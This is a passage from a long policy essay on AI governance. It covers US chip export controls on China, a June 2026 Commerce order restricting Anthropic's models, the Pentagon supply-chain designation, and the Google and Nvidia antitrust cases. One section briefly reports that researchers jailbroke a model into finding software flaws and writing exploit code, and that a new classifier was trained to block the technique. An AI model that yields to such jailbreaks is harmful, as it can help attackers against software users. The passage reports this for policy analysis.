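A government decides when an export control ends, whereas OpenAI alone decides when its September pause ends. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. These cases are the hardest test of the overshadowing argument, because the companies that obeyed are among the world's richest and lost business by doing so.

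### How a licence works

An export licence is permission to make a sale that the law otherwise forbids. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, controls chips above certain levels of performance. A company that wants to sell one has to check which country the chip is going to, where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, and how the buyer will use it. If any answer triggers a control, the seller must apply to BIS for a licence, which BIS can refuse, grant or grant with conditions. For most sales to the United Arab Emirates, BIS starts from a presumption of approval, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Officials have much more freedom when BIS decides case by case.

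The controls also let the United States use its control over part of the supply chain to stop sales between foreign companies. A chip made in Taiwan with American technology can fall under US law, and it remains subject to that law after someone builds it into a foreign server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

Hale's account of property also fits licences well, because the government forbids a sale and can then charge for allowing it. In August 2025 the White House announced that Nvidia would get licences to sell its H20 chip in China and give the government 15% of the revenue, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States, as Gamereactor's *US accuses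 two Chinese men of smuggling Nvidia chips* reported. Such payments are legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a chip maker that would rather pay than lose its licence has little reason to sue.

### Four years of changing limits

The October 2022 limits applied only to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia created the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. A year after the first limits, BIS tightened the rules to cover chips like the A800 and H800. It also extended them to the Middle East and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

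The main measure is now total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,400. But it moves data to and from memory faster than an H100, which helps with inference (running a finished model), where the chip often has to wait for data. The limit therefore held Chinese developers back more in training than in inference.

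| Date | Change in US policy | Effect on Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on speed and connections | No A100 or H100, but the A800 and H800 remain legal |
| October 2023 | Tighter performance limits | No A800 or H800; Nvidia designs the H20 |
| April 2025 | Ban on the H20 | H20 sales stop until the summer |
| August 2025 | H20 licences for 15% of the revenue | Licensed customers can buy the H20 |
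| December 2025 | H200 licences announced, with a 25% payment | Approved customers can hope for a chip over six times as fast as the H20 |
| November 2026 | Control on remote access | Foreign data centres need permission to rent them chips in bulk |

The most ambitious American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, never took effect in practice. The outgoing Biden administration published it in January 2025, and it required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country. Eighteen close allies got easier terms, while many other countries faced caps on how much they could buy, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Under it, BIS would have rationed compute among most of the world's countries.

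Allied governments and American AI companies both objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) notes. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule burdened industry, offended countries in the "second tier" and stifled innovation, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The decision suited several governments as well as the industry, and the new president had his own reasons to drop his predecessor's rule.

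Trade talks with China weakened another control. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of. Until then, a blacklisted company could keep buying through a new subsidiary, much as Firm A fooled the registry in the invented case. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports that BIS suspended the new rule for a year after negotiations with Beijing.

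Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for the company's return to the Chinese market, and Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) credits him with helping to win it. This is good evidence for the overshadowing argument. The controls cost Nvidia sales while they lasted, but the company helped get them loosened without a vote in Congress. In the three months to 26 July 2026, customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or about 8%.

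Nvidia also depends on the president's goodwill. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over his personal conduct, and the board soon reinstated him. According to unnamed people cited by HeadTopics, Trump and Vice-President JD Vance personally intervened in that decision, partly because they saw Huang as a protector of American open-weight models.

Companies' views on chip controls tend to match their interests. Nvidia's Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps the country dependent on American technology, and Nvidia earns money from the sales. Amodei argues that the sales help Anthropic's Chinese competitors catch up. Either could be right, so evidence of the controls' effect has to come from what happened in China.

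### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Chip smuggling depends on sellers who don't know, or don't ask, who the real buyer is. In December 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over a network that allegedly used front buyers, false paperwork and relabelled hardware, Gamereactor reported. The network had tried to export at least $160 million worth of controlled chips, including H100s and H200s. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Trump announced the licences that would let Nvidia sell H200s at almost the same time as the government was prosecuting people for smuggling them.

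Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies' known holdings at the end of 2025 were about a million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% for their share of the world total and a world stock of about 20 million. If the smuggled chips were all as fast as an H100, 140,000 of them would add about a seventh to those holdings. That would matter a great deal to one laboratory, but it would raise China's share of the world total by less than one percentage point.

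Renting chips was easier and usually legal. A company in Singapore or Malaysia could buy them and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet, so no chips were exported to China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that Chinese companies could use restricted chips this way. BIS warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese customers might support weapons or military intelligence, and would then require a licence, but it did not forbid ordinary rental.

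BIS restricted the rental of advanced chips on 16 November 2026. Anyone who knows that such chips are going to a data centre that gives a company from China or any of 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran, access to more than 12 million TPP must now get a licence. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, these would take about thirteen months to perform 10²⁵ operations, roughly what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The rule therefore lets these companies rent enough compute without a licence to run models and do small training runs, but hardly enough to train frontier models.

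Earlier controls applied mainly to the sale of a chip, but the new one continues to apply afterwards. A data centre needs permission to start serving a large Chinese customer, even years after buying its chips. If it refuses to identify its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knew of the forbidden use. Suppliers therefore have to investigate their customers' customers, which BIS could hardly do alone.

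The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments every month. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a US licence for chips that Amazon can install in Malaysia without one. Although the rule is aimed at China, it may increase the American hyperscalers' share of compute in Southeast Asia.

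This narrower replacement came 18 months after the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, it grew about fivefold in that time. Data centres in Singapore and elsewhere expanded during those months, HeadTopics reports. One company under suspicion is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that bought Nvidia chips. American authorities had investigated it for over two years when, in November, the government blacklisted it and disclosed a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026), and Nvidia says it cut off sales to the company in June 2025.

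Congress could make some of these controls harder to reverse. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require makers of advanced chips to build in a way to check each chip's location, so that an inspector could notice if a chip sold to Malaysia was in Shanghai.

### What the controls did to China's compute

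China's share of about 5% is weaker evidence that the controls work than it appears, because American hyperscalers spend far more on AI chips than Chinese companies do and would own most of the world's compute even without controls. European companies also own few AI chips, although the United States has never restricted chip exports to Europe as tightly as exports to China.

Individual transactions show more clearly why Chinese companies lack compute. A company in China that pays a smuggler extra for an H100 evidently wanted the chip and could not buy it normally because of the American controls. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. However, according to a Financial Times report cited by Liberal.gr, China's own internet regulator cut off a supply of compute in September 2025 by ordering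 companies including ByteDance and Alibaba not to buy the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China within the American limits.

The 2026 licences have made the causes harder to separate. BIS approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to data that a House committee released. These chips would nearly double China's known holdings if all were H200s, each counted as one H100-equivalent, but would add only about 13% if all were H20s. Approved chips may never arrive, because the buyer, the seller or the Chinese government can still stop the sale. Even 900,000 H200s would be only about 1.5% of the world's compute at the end of 2026 if the total triples during the year.

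The controls have had much less effect on the quality of Chinese models. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed American models by several months. Efficient methods, distillation and rented chips may help explain why the gap is so small. A shortage of chips probably affects how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve more than it affects the quality of their best models, so comparing each side's best model misses these effects.

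Huang's argument for selling also has a longer-term version. When BIS blocks a sale, the Chinese buyer may spend the money on Huawei chips instead. Huawei can use the income to improve its next chip, and programmers who write for Huawei's chips stop depending on CUDA. Eventually the controls might make themselves ineffective, because China would no longer need the products that the United States can withhold.

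This is plausible for demand but weaker for supply. Huawei may have more willing customers than it can serve, because its manufacturer SMIC has no EUV machines and Chinese memory makers are behind in HBM. More orders do not quickly remove those obstacles. China was also subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and its order against the RTX Pro 6000D suggests that it wants substitutes even when American chips are available. The controls have probably sped up an existing policy, though nobody can measure by how much.

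BIS has also tried to limit the use of Chinese substitutes. According to Wiley Rein, it warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American law, because Huawei had probably needed controlled technology to make them. The warning may discourage a bank in Brazil from buying Ascend chips, but it is unlikely to stop a Chinese company with no business in the United States.

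The controls have therefore constrained Chinese developers' access to compute, though not completely. They have also moved part of the decision about chip sales to Washington. Before October 2022, Nvidia and its Chinese customers could decide between themselves whether to trade in its best chips. A sale of the H200 now also depends on an official who can change the decision from one month to the next.

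### The order of 12 June 2026

Commerce had controlled chip exports for years before it used similar powers on a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreign employees working in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow,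 2026) describes the order as the first export control on specific AI models.

Anthropic said that evening that the letter did not explain the danger in detail. Officials had told the company verbally about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested its own older models and two competitors' models, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but other laboratories could check it.

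The government may have had another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with it. A company needs to know the reason for an order to know how to satisfy it, because a better safeguard fixes a jailbreak but does nothing about a model that an adversary has already copied.

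On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners and to its own foreign employees, but left the control on Fable 5 in place. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure therefore regained access to Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, while hundreds of millions of people still could not use Fable 5, the safer one. Commerce lifted both controls on 30 June.

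### Whether access is an export

Commerce's June letter was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS has sent many such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment, but they usually concern particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The June letter instead covered every foreign national in the world.

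Lutnick cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation fits the order badly, because a Canadian lawyer who used Fable 5 to draft a lease also lost access, and Canada is not one of those countries. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

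The more basic question is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad asks its model a question. The user receives an answer but not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and that in 2016 it said potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology. According to Mayer Brown, BIS also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export.

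Commerce's best answer is that access to a model may slowly transfer the technology itself through distillation, which Anthropic has often complained about. But BIS already has a rule for a similar problem. BIS does not count showing a program's compiled code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The pending Remote Access Security Act also suggests that BIS lacks this power today, since Congress would have little reason to grant a power BIS already had. The November chip rule avoids this problem by tying the licence to the physical chip and the data centre's use of it, so BIS does not have to call a login an export. The June order could not do the same because it involved no physical object. Commerce withdrew it a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which removed most of the reason for a court to rule on it.

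### What each side conceded

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. In exchange for the end of the licence requirement, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and some of its compute for government research. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so some of these promises formalised what it was already doing.

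The government dropped the licence requirement without publishing a general standard. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the order may have been a mistake, or it may have brought a modest improvement with serious drawbacks.

The order changed Anthropic's conduct, but it may not have kept much dangerous capability from anyone. Hoefer distinguishes controls based on incremental risk, which depend on what a model adds to the tools already available, from controls based on capability, which apply whenever a model can do something sensitive. Anthropic's defence works only under an incremental standard. A government that looks only at capability could have controlled Fable 5, and nearly every other frontier model, regardless of what Kimi K2.7 could do.

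The executive gained partial control over the release of frontier models, and not only Anthropic's. On 26 June another developer, at officials' request, launched its new models for only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The White House had reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). A company that had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier would need a good reason to refuse such a request.

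### The Pentagon and its supplier

Anthropic had already lost a dispute with the government over who decides how its models may be used. It held a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

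Any customer may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The designation went further because it also bound other companies. For example, a firm that builds aircraft parts for the military and checks its drawings with Claude has to stop using Claude for that work, and may drop it altogether to be safe.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under one statute, which applies only where there is a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The judge held that openly enforcing contract terms does not meet that requirement. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

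On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. It accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority also found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's opinions, had caused the ban.

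Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that honestly enforces terms officials dislike. The ruling could cover a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay, since it too can stop a product from working. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by the start of December.

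The dispute supports the overshadowing argument, with the state as the strong actor. Anthropic tried to constrain the world's most powerful military with a contract term, and the military ended the contract. But the government did not get what it wanted either, because Anthropic kept both of its limits. The company estimates that this cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and a poorer supplier might have given in, but Anthropic's reported valuation still rose above $900 billion.

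### Presidential regulation and the case for speed

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this way of governing "presidential regulation". The president and his officials use broad existing powers to press individual companies into agreements, instead of going through legislation or ordinary rulemaking. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's summary, Meyer and Sitaraman consider this less transparent, less accountable and less stable than the alternatives.

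The controls of 2025 and 2026 fit all of this. The public read the order against Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and learned how many chips Chinese companies could buy only because a House committee released the figures. Nobody could object to the June order before it took effect, and affected customers could only sue afterwards. The H20 went from forbidden to licensed within about four months, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A company in this position may find a good relationship with the president more useful than a good legal argument. The Business Times opinion column *Nvidia’s shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* draws that lesson from Huang's return.

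Alexander Hamilton defended executive discretion in *Federalist No. 70* (1788), arguing that a single executive can act more quickly and secretly than an assembly. Hoefer applies a similar argument to AI, writing that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". If an official must prove a model is dangerous before suspending it, an attacker may have finished by the time the proof is ready. Publishing the reasons for a suspension could also show attackers which technique to try.

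These are good reasons for acting quickly, but they weaken as evidence comes in. Suppose a suspension costs a developer and its customers $50 million a day, and officials see a 10% chance that the model will let attackers do $1 billion of damage a day. The expected damage is $100 million a day, so they should suspend the model at once. If three days of testing then reduce the chance to 1%, the expected damage falls to $10 million a day, and they should restore the model. A three-day suspension would cost $150 million, and an 18-day suspension would cost $900 million.

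A statute could allow an immediate suspension and still limit what follows. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the June order a "standardless export letter", objecting more to the missing standard than to the power itself. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Ted Lieu argued for a "kill switch" in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from his office. Such a law could make every emergency order lapse after a few days unless a judge had seen the evidence and extended it. Commerce could then still have suspended Fable 5 on that Friday evening, but it would have had to defend the decision the following week.

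## Competition law and public computing

Competition law and public computing are meant to increase the number of organisations that have AI models or the chips to build them, whereas an emergency order only gives officials a say over a model that already exists. Competition law stops a dominant company from shutting out its rivals or buying them. With public computing, a government pays for chips and lets researchers and start-ups use them.

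### What competition law can reach

American competition law, usually called antitrust law, deals with three kinds of conduct. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as an agreement between two cloud companies to fix the hourly price of renting a chip. It also forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. European law has similar rules.

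None of these rules forbids a company from being large. In 1966 the Supreme Court distinguished illegal monopolies from growth that results from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Google can spend its advertising profits on data centres until it owns a quarter of the world's AI compute without breaking any of these rules. In the 20% cap example, a court could act if Firm A made its memory supplier promise not to serve anyone else, but it could not act against Firm A just for owning 60,000 chips.

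Since most of the concentration in AI comes from spending, competition law can do little to reverse it. The law is better at protecting challengers, especially when authorities can act before a merger. In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors also use. Nvidia gave up the $40 billion deal two months later, and Arm remained independent. Nvidia still became the dominant seller of AI chips with its own products.

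### Two monopolies and no break-up

Google has lost two large monopoly cases but kept every business the government wanted it to sell. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search by paying browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make it their default search engine. Search engines improve by using data on what people search for and click on, so the deals also kept rivals from improving. Google's share of American searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies.

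The other case concerned the tools that sell advertising space on websites. A publisher uses an ad server to choose the ad for each space, and an ad exchange to hold an auction among advertisers. According to a filing by the Department of Justice (2025), Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for both tools and had tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX.

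AdX charges publishers a 20% fee, so a winning bid of $10 leaves the publisher $8. An exchange that charged 10% could leave the publisher $8.10 from a bid of only $9. But Google's buying tool AdWords steered its many advertisers towards AdX, and a publisher that wanted those advertisers' money had to run AdX and DFP together. An exchange with a lower fee could therefore lose even when it offered the publisher more.

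| | Search | Advertising technology |
|---|---|---|
| Remedies decision | 2 September 2025 | 2 September 2026 |
| Break-up refused | Sale of the Chrome browser; possible later sale of Android | Sale of AdX; publication of the code for DFP's final auction; possible later sale of the rest of DFP |
| Main terms | No exclusive deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app; Google must share some search data and supply search results to qualified competitors | No tying of AdX to DFP; AdX must send live bids to rival tools; publishers can export their data; AdWords may not favour Google's tools |
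| What Google may still do | Pay to be the default, if partners can change their choice every year | Own tools for both buyers and sellers |
| Duration | Six years | Six years |

Brinkema's two-page order, as reported by PPC Land, set out the three structural remedies in the advertising case. Her 106-page opinion, which followed two weeks later, requires Google to open AdX to Prebid, an open-source tool that many publishers already use to compare bids. In the example, Prebid would compare $8.10 with $8, and the cheaper exchange would win.

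Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome mainly because he could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to its exclusive deals. The deals had helped Google, but so had good engineering and heavy investment. Under an earlier ruling against Microsoft, a court that orders a breakup needs clearer evidence that illegal conduct produced the monopoly than one that imposes other remedies. Mehta also doubted that Chrome would work well without Google's infrastructure. Over 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and the government's own economist expected a sale to shift only about 7% of the market to rivals.

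*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that Judge Brinkema thought separating AdX would be too complex and that conduct rules could achieve the same result. She also accepted Google's argument that courts do not order divestitures for unlawful tying, and criticised the government for having no committed buyer. Montoya replies that no buyer would commit before inspecting the business.

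### What AI did to the two cases

No witness at the 2023 Google search trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Judge Mehta wrote that the question had become partly how to stop Google's dominance in search from spreading to AI. He therefore extended the ban on exclusive deals to AI products, so Google cannot pay a phone maker to carry Gemini and exclude ChatGPT.

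AI also made the future harder to predict, and Mehta wrote that prediction is "not exactly a judge's forte". But he rejected Google's claim that AI had already made search competitive. Microsoft had used AI to improve its search engine Bing, yet Bing had not become the default for any new distributor and, to his knowledge, had gained no market share. The start-up Neeva had built a search engine on AI but left the market because it could not reach enough users.

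Brinkema thought AI might "threaten the stability and growth" of ordinary website advertising, which counted against a break-up. Montoya objects that Mehta reasoned similarly about search, and that Google has since strengthened its position there. Her criticism is stronger for advertising than for search, where Mehta let Google keep Chrome mainly on grounds of causation. Still, a court that expects AI to weaken Google has to consider who will own the AI, and Google already has more AI compute than any other company.

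### Whether conduct rules can open a market

A company that owns both an ad exchange and an ad server profits when one favours the other, and a conduct rule leaves that motive in place. The Department of Justice argued in its brief that such a rule would require the court to manage "competition-by-decree" and turn judges and plaintiffs into "ad tech bureaucrats". A different owner of Google's exchange, AdX, would have no reason to favour Google's ad server, DFP, and would need much less supervision.

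Google answered that its engineers had designed workable rules. By Google's account, the government's lead economist had conceded under questioning that well-crafted and enforced conduct rules would make a sale unnecessary. That concession applies only if the rules are in fact well crafted and enforced. Digiday's *Google's ad tech remedies decoded* reports that the court-appointed monitor will report every three months, and that Google will have over a month to respond before anyone can take a complaint to the judge. Brinkema also left out DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers, because the government had not shown its role in the illegal conduct.

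The market covered by her ruling is also shrinking, so Google could obey every rule and still lose little. Digiday reports that the share of AdWords impressions going to ordinary website display ads fell from over 40% in 2019 to 11% in 2025, while streaming television and other formats grew.

AdExchanger reported that Brinkema also suggested conduct rules would help sooner than a break-up, which Google would fight through years of appeals. The search case has so far given this argument mixed support. On 30 October 2026, almost a year after issuing the final terms, Mehta was worried that Google's rivals were still waiting for the data and search results (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). The advertising remedies are expected to take up to 15 months to build, and in October the two sides still disagreed about timing and monitoring (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ,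 Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight*). But a break-up would have required years of work to separate the businesses, in addition to the appeals.

Shared search results could help Google's AI competitors. A committee of technical experts told Mehta in November that AI companies could receive them without using them for "grounding", where a model bases its answers on documents it has just retrieved (Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). A chatbot could then display Google's links, but its model could not use them to write a better answer. Sharing data about people's searches also conflicts with privacy law's aim of limiting how many organizations hold such data.

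Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, interviewed two critics who blame different people for the weak remedies. Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accuses the judges of cowardice. Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, blames enforcers for bringing too little engineering evidence. Mehta's opinion fits Kshirsagar's explanation better, because its account of how hard it would be to separate Chrome relies heavily on the Google executive in charge of Chrome and on a computer scientist who testified for Google.

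Lynn still considers the cases a large victory, because he thinks years of litigation kept Google from making other harmful acquisitions. This effect may be real even if no judgment reflects it, since nobody can count mergers that Google never proposed.

The Justice Department and the FTC have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In one of these cases, a judge ruled in November 2025 that Meta did not hold a monopoly and could keep Instagram and WhatsApp. This record could be used to support the overshadowing argument, but the law already protects size gained lawfully, and a judge who rules for a company on that basis may be following the law rather than yielding to the company.

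The Google search case is still on appeal. Enforcers want the appeals court to reconsider Google's payments to Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states say that without a ban on these payments, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google argues that it competed on the merits and broke no law (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The court will hear this appeal and the Meta appeal in January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026). That is more than six years after the government sued Google over search.

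### Partnerships, hires and purchases

A large company can gain influence over a developer without buying it. In January 2025, FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares of revenue, consultation rights and some exclusive rights. The developers committed to spending much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

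The staff warned that such terms could make it expensive for a developer to switch cloud providers and could give the provider sensitive information about a competitor. They didn't conclude that any deal was illegal. Two commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman days later, supported the factual sections but not the section on possible harm to competition. Since then, Anthropic has rented compute from several suppliers, including SpaceX, so at least one of these developers was not locked in to a single provider.

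Merger law is harder to apply to deals known as acqui-hires. Companies normally have to notify American authorities before one buys enough of the other's shares or assets. If the buyer instead hires the founders and most of the staff and takes a non-exclusive licence to the technology, the deal may fall outside the notification rules. The start-up remains a registered company, like the two that Firm A set up to get round the 20% cap, but it may have stopped competing.

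In 2024 Microsoft hired nearly everyone at the AI developer Inflection, including its chief executive, and licensed its technology. British authorities treated the deal as a merger and cleared it, while the European Commission dropped the matter for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired Groq's founder, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. The deal removed much of the independent talent behind a competing kind of chip.

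Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC was examining whether companies structure such deals to avoid notification, but American authorities had not acted against one by late November, Mayer Brown reports. The European Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 would make it easier to examine a deal that eliminates a future competitor. Regulators can write a rule that covers the hiring of teams, but it must also leave engineers free to change jobs. When ten researchers leave a laboratory for the same employer, that can be ordinary competition for workers.

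Nvidia is also making a conventional purchase. According to The Next Web, it confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the platform open. American law normally requires the parties to a deal this large to notify the authorities and wait at least 30 days before completing it. An authority worried about the deal could make Nvidia's promise enforceable, for instance by requiring Hugging Face to treat models that run best on AMD or Google chips the same as those built for Nvidia's. Without such a condition, Nvidia could break its promise once developers have no alternative platform.

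LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia could also face an antitrust suit over its arrangements to help smaller cloud companies buy its chips. A court would consider whether Nvidia's terms kept customers from buying other chips, and whether that shut competitors out of a large enough part of the market. The financing would not be illegal just because the money returns to Nvidia through chip sales.

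### Permission to slow down together

Amodei has argued that a developer that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one. But if the leading developers agreed to slow down together, they could break the Sherman Act. In 2026, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

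Competition authorities have good reason to distrust agreements to delay a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing, along with Daimler, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. In both cases, according to the authorities, an agreement left the public with dirtier air.

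If AI developers agreed to delay dangerous models, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would produce unsafe buildings. The Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition and that defendants could not ask judges to reverse that choice. AI developers that want legal certainty would therefore need help from Congress or the executive.

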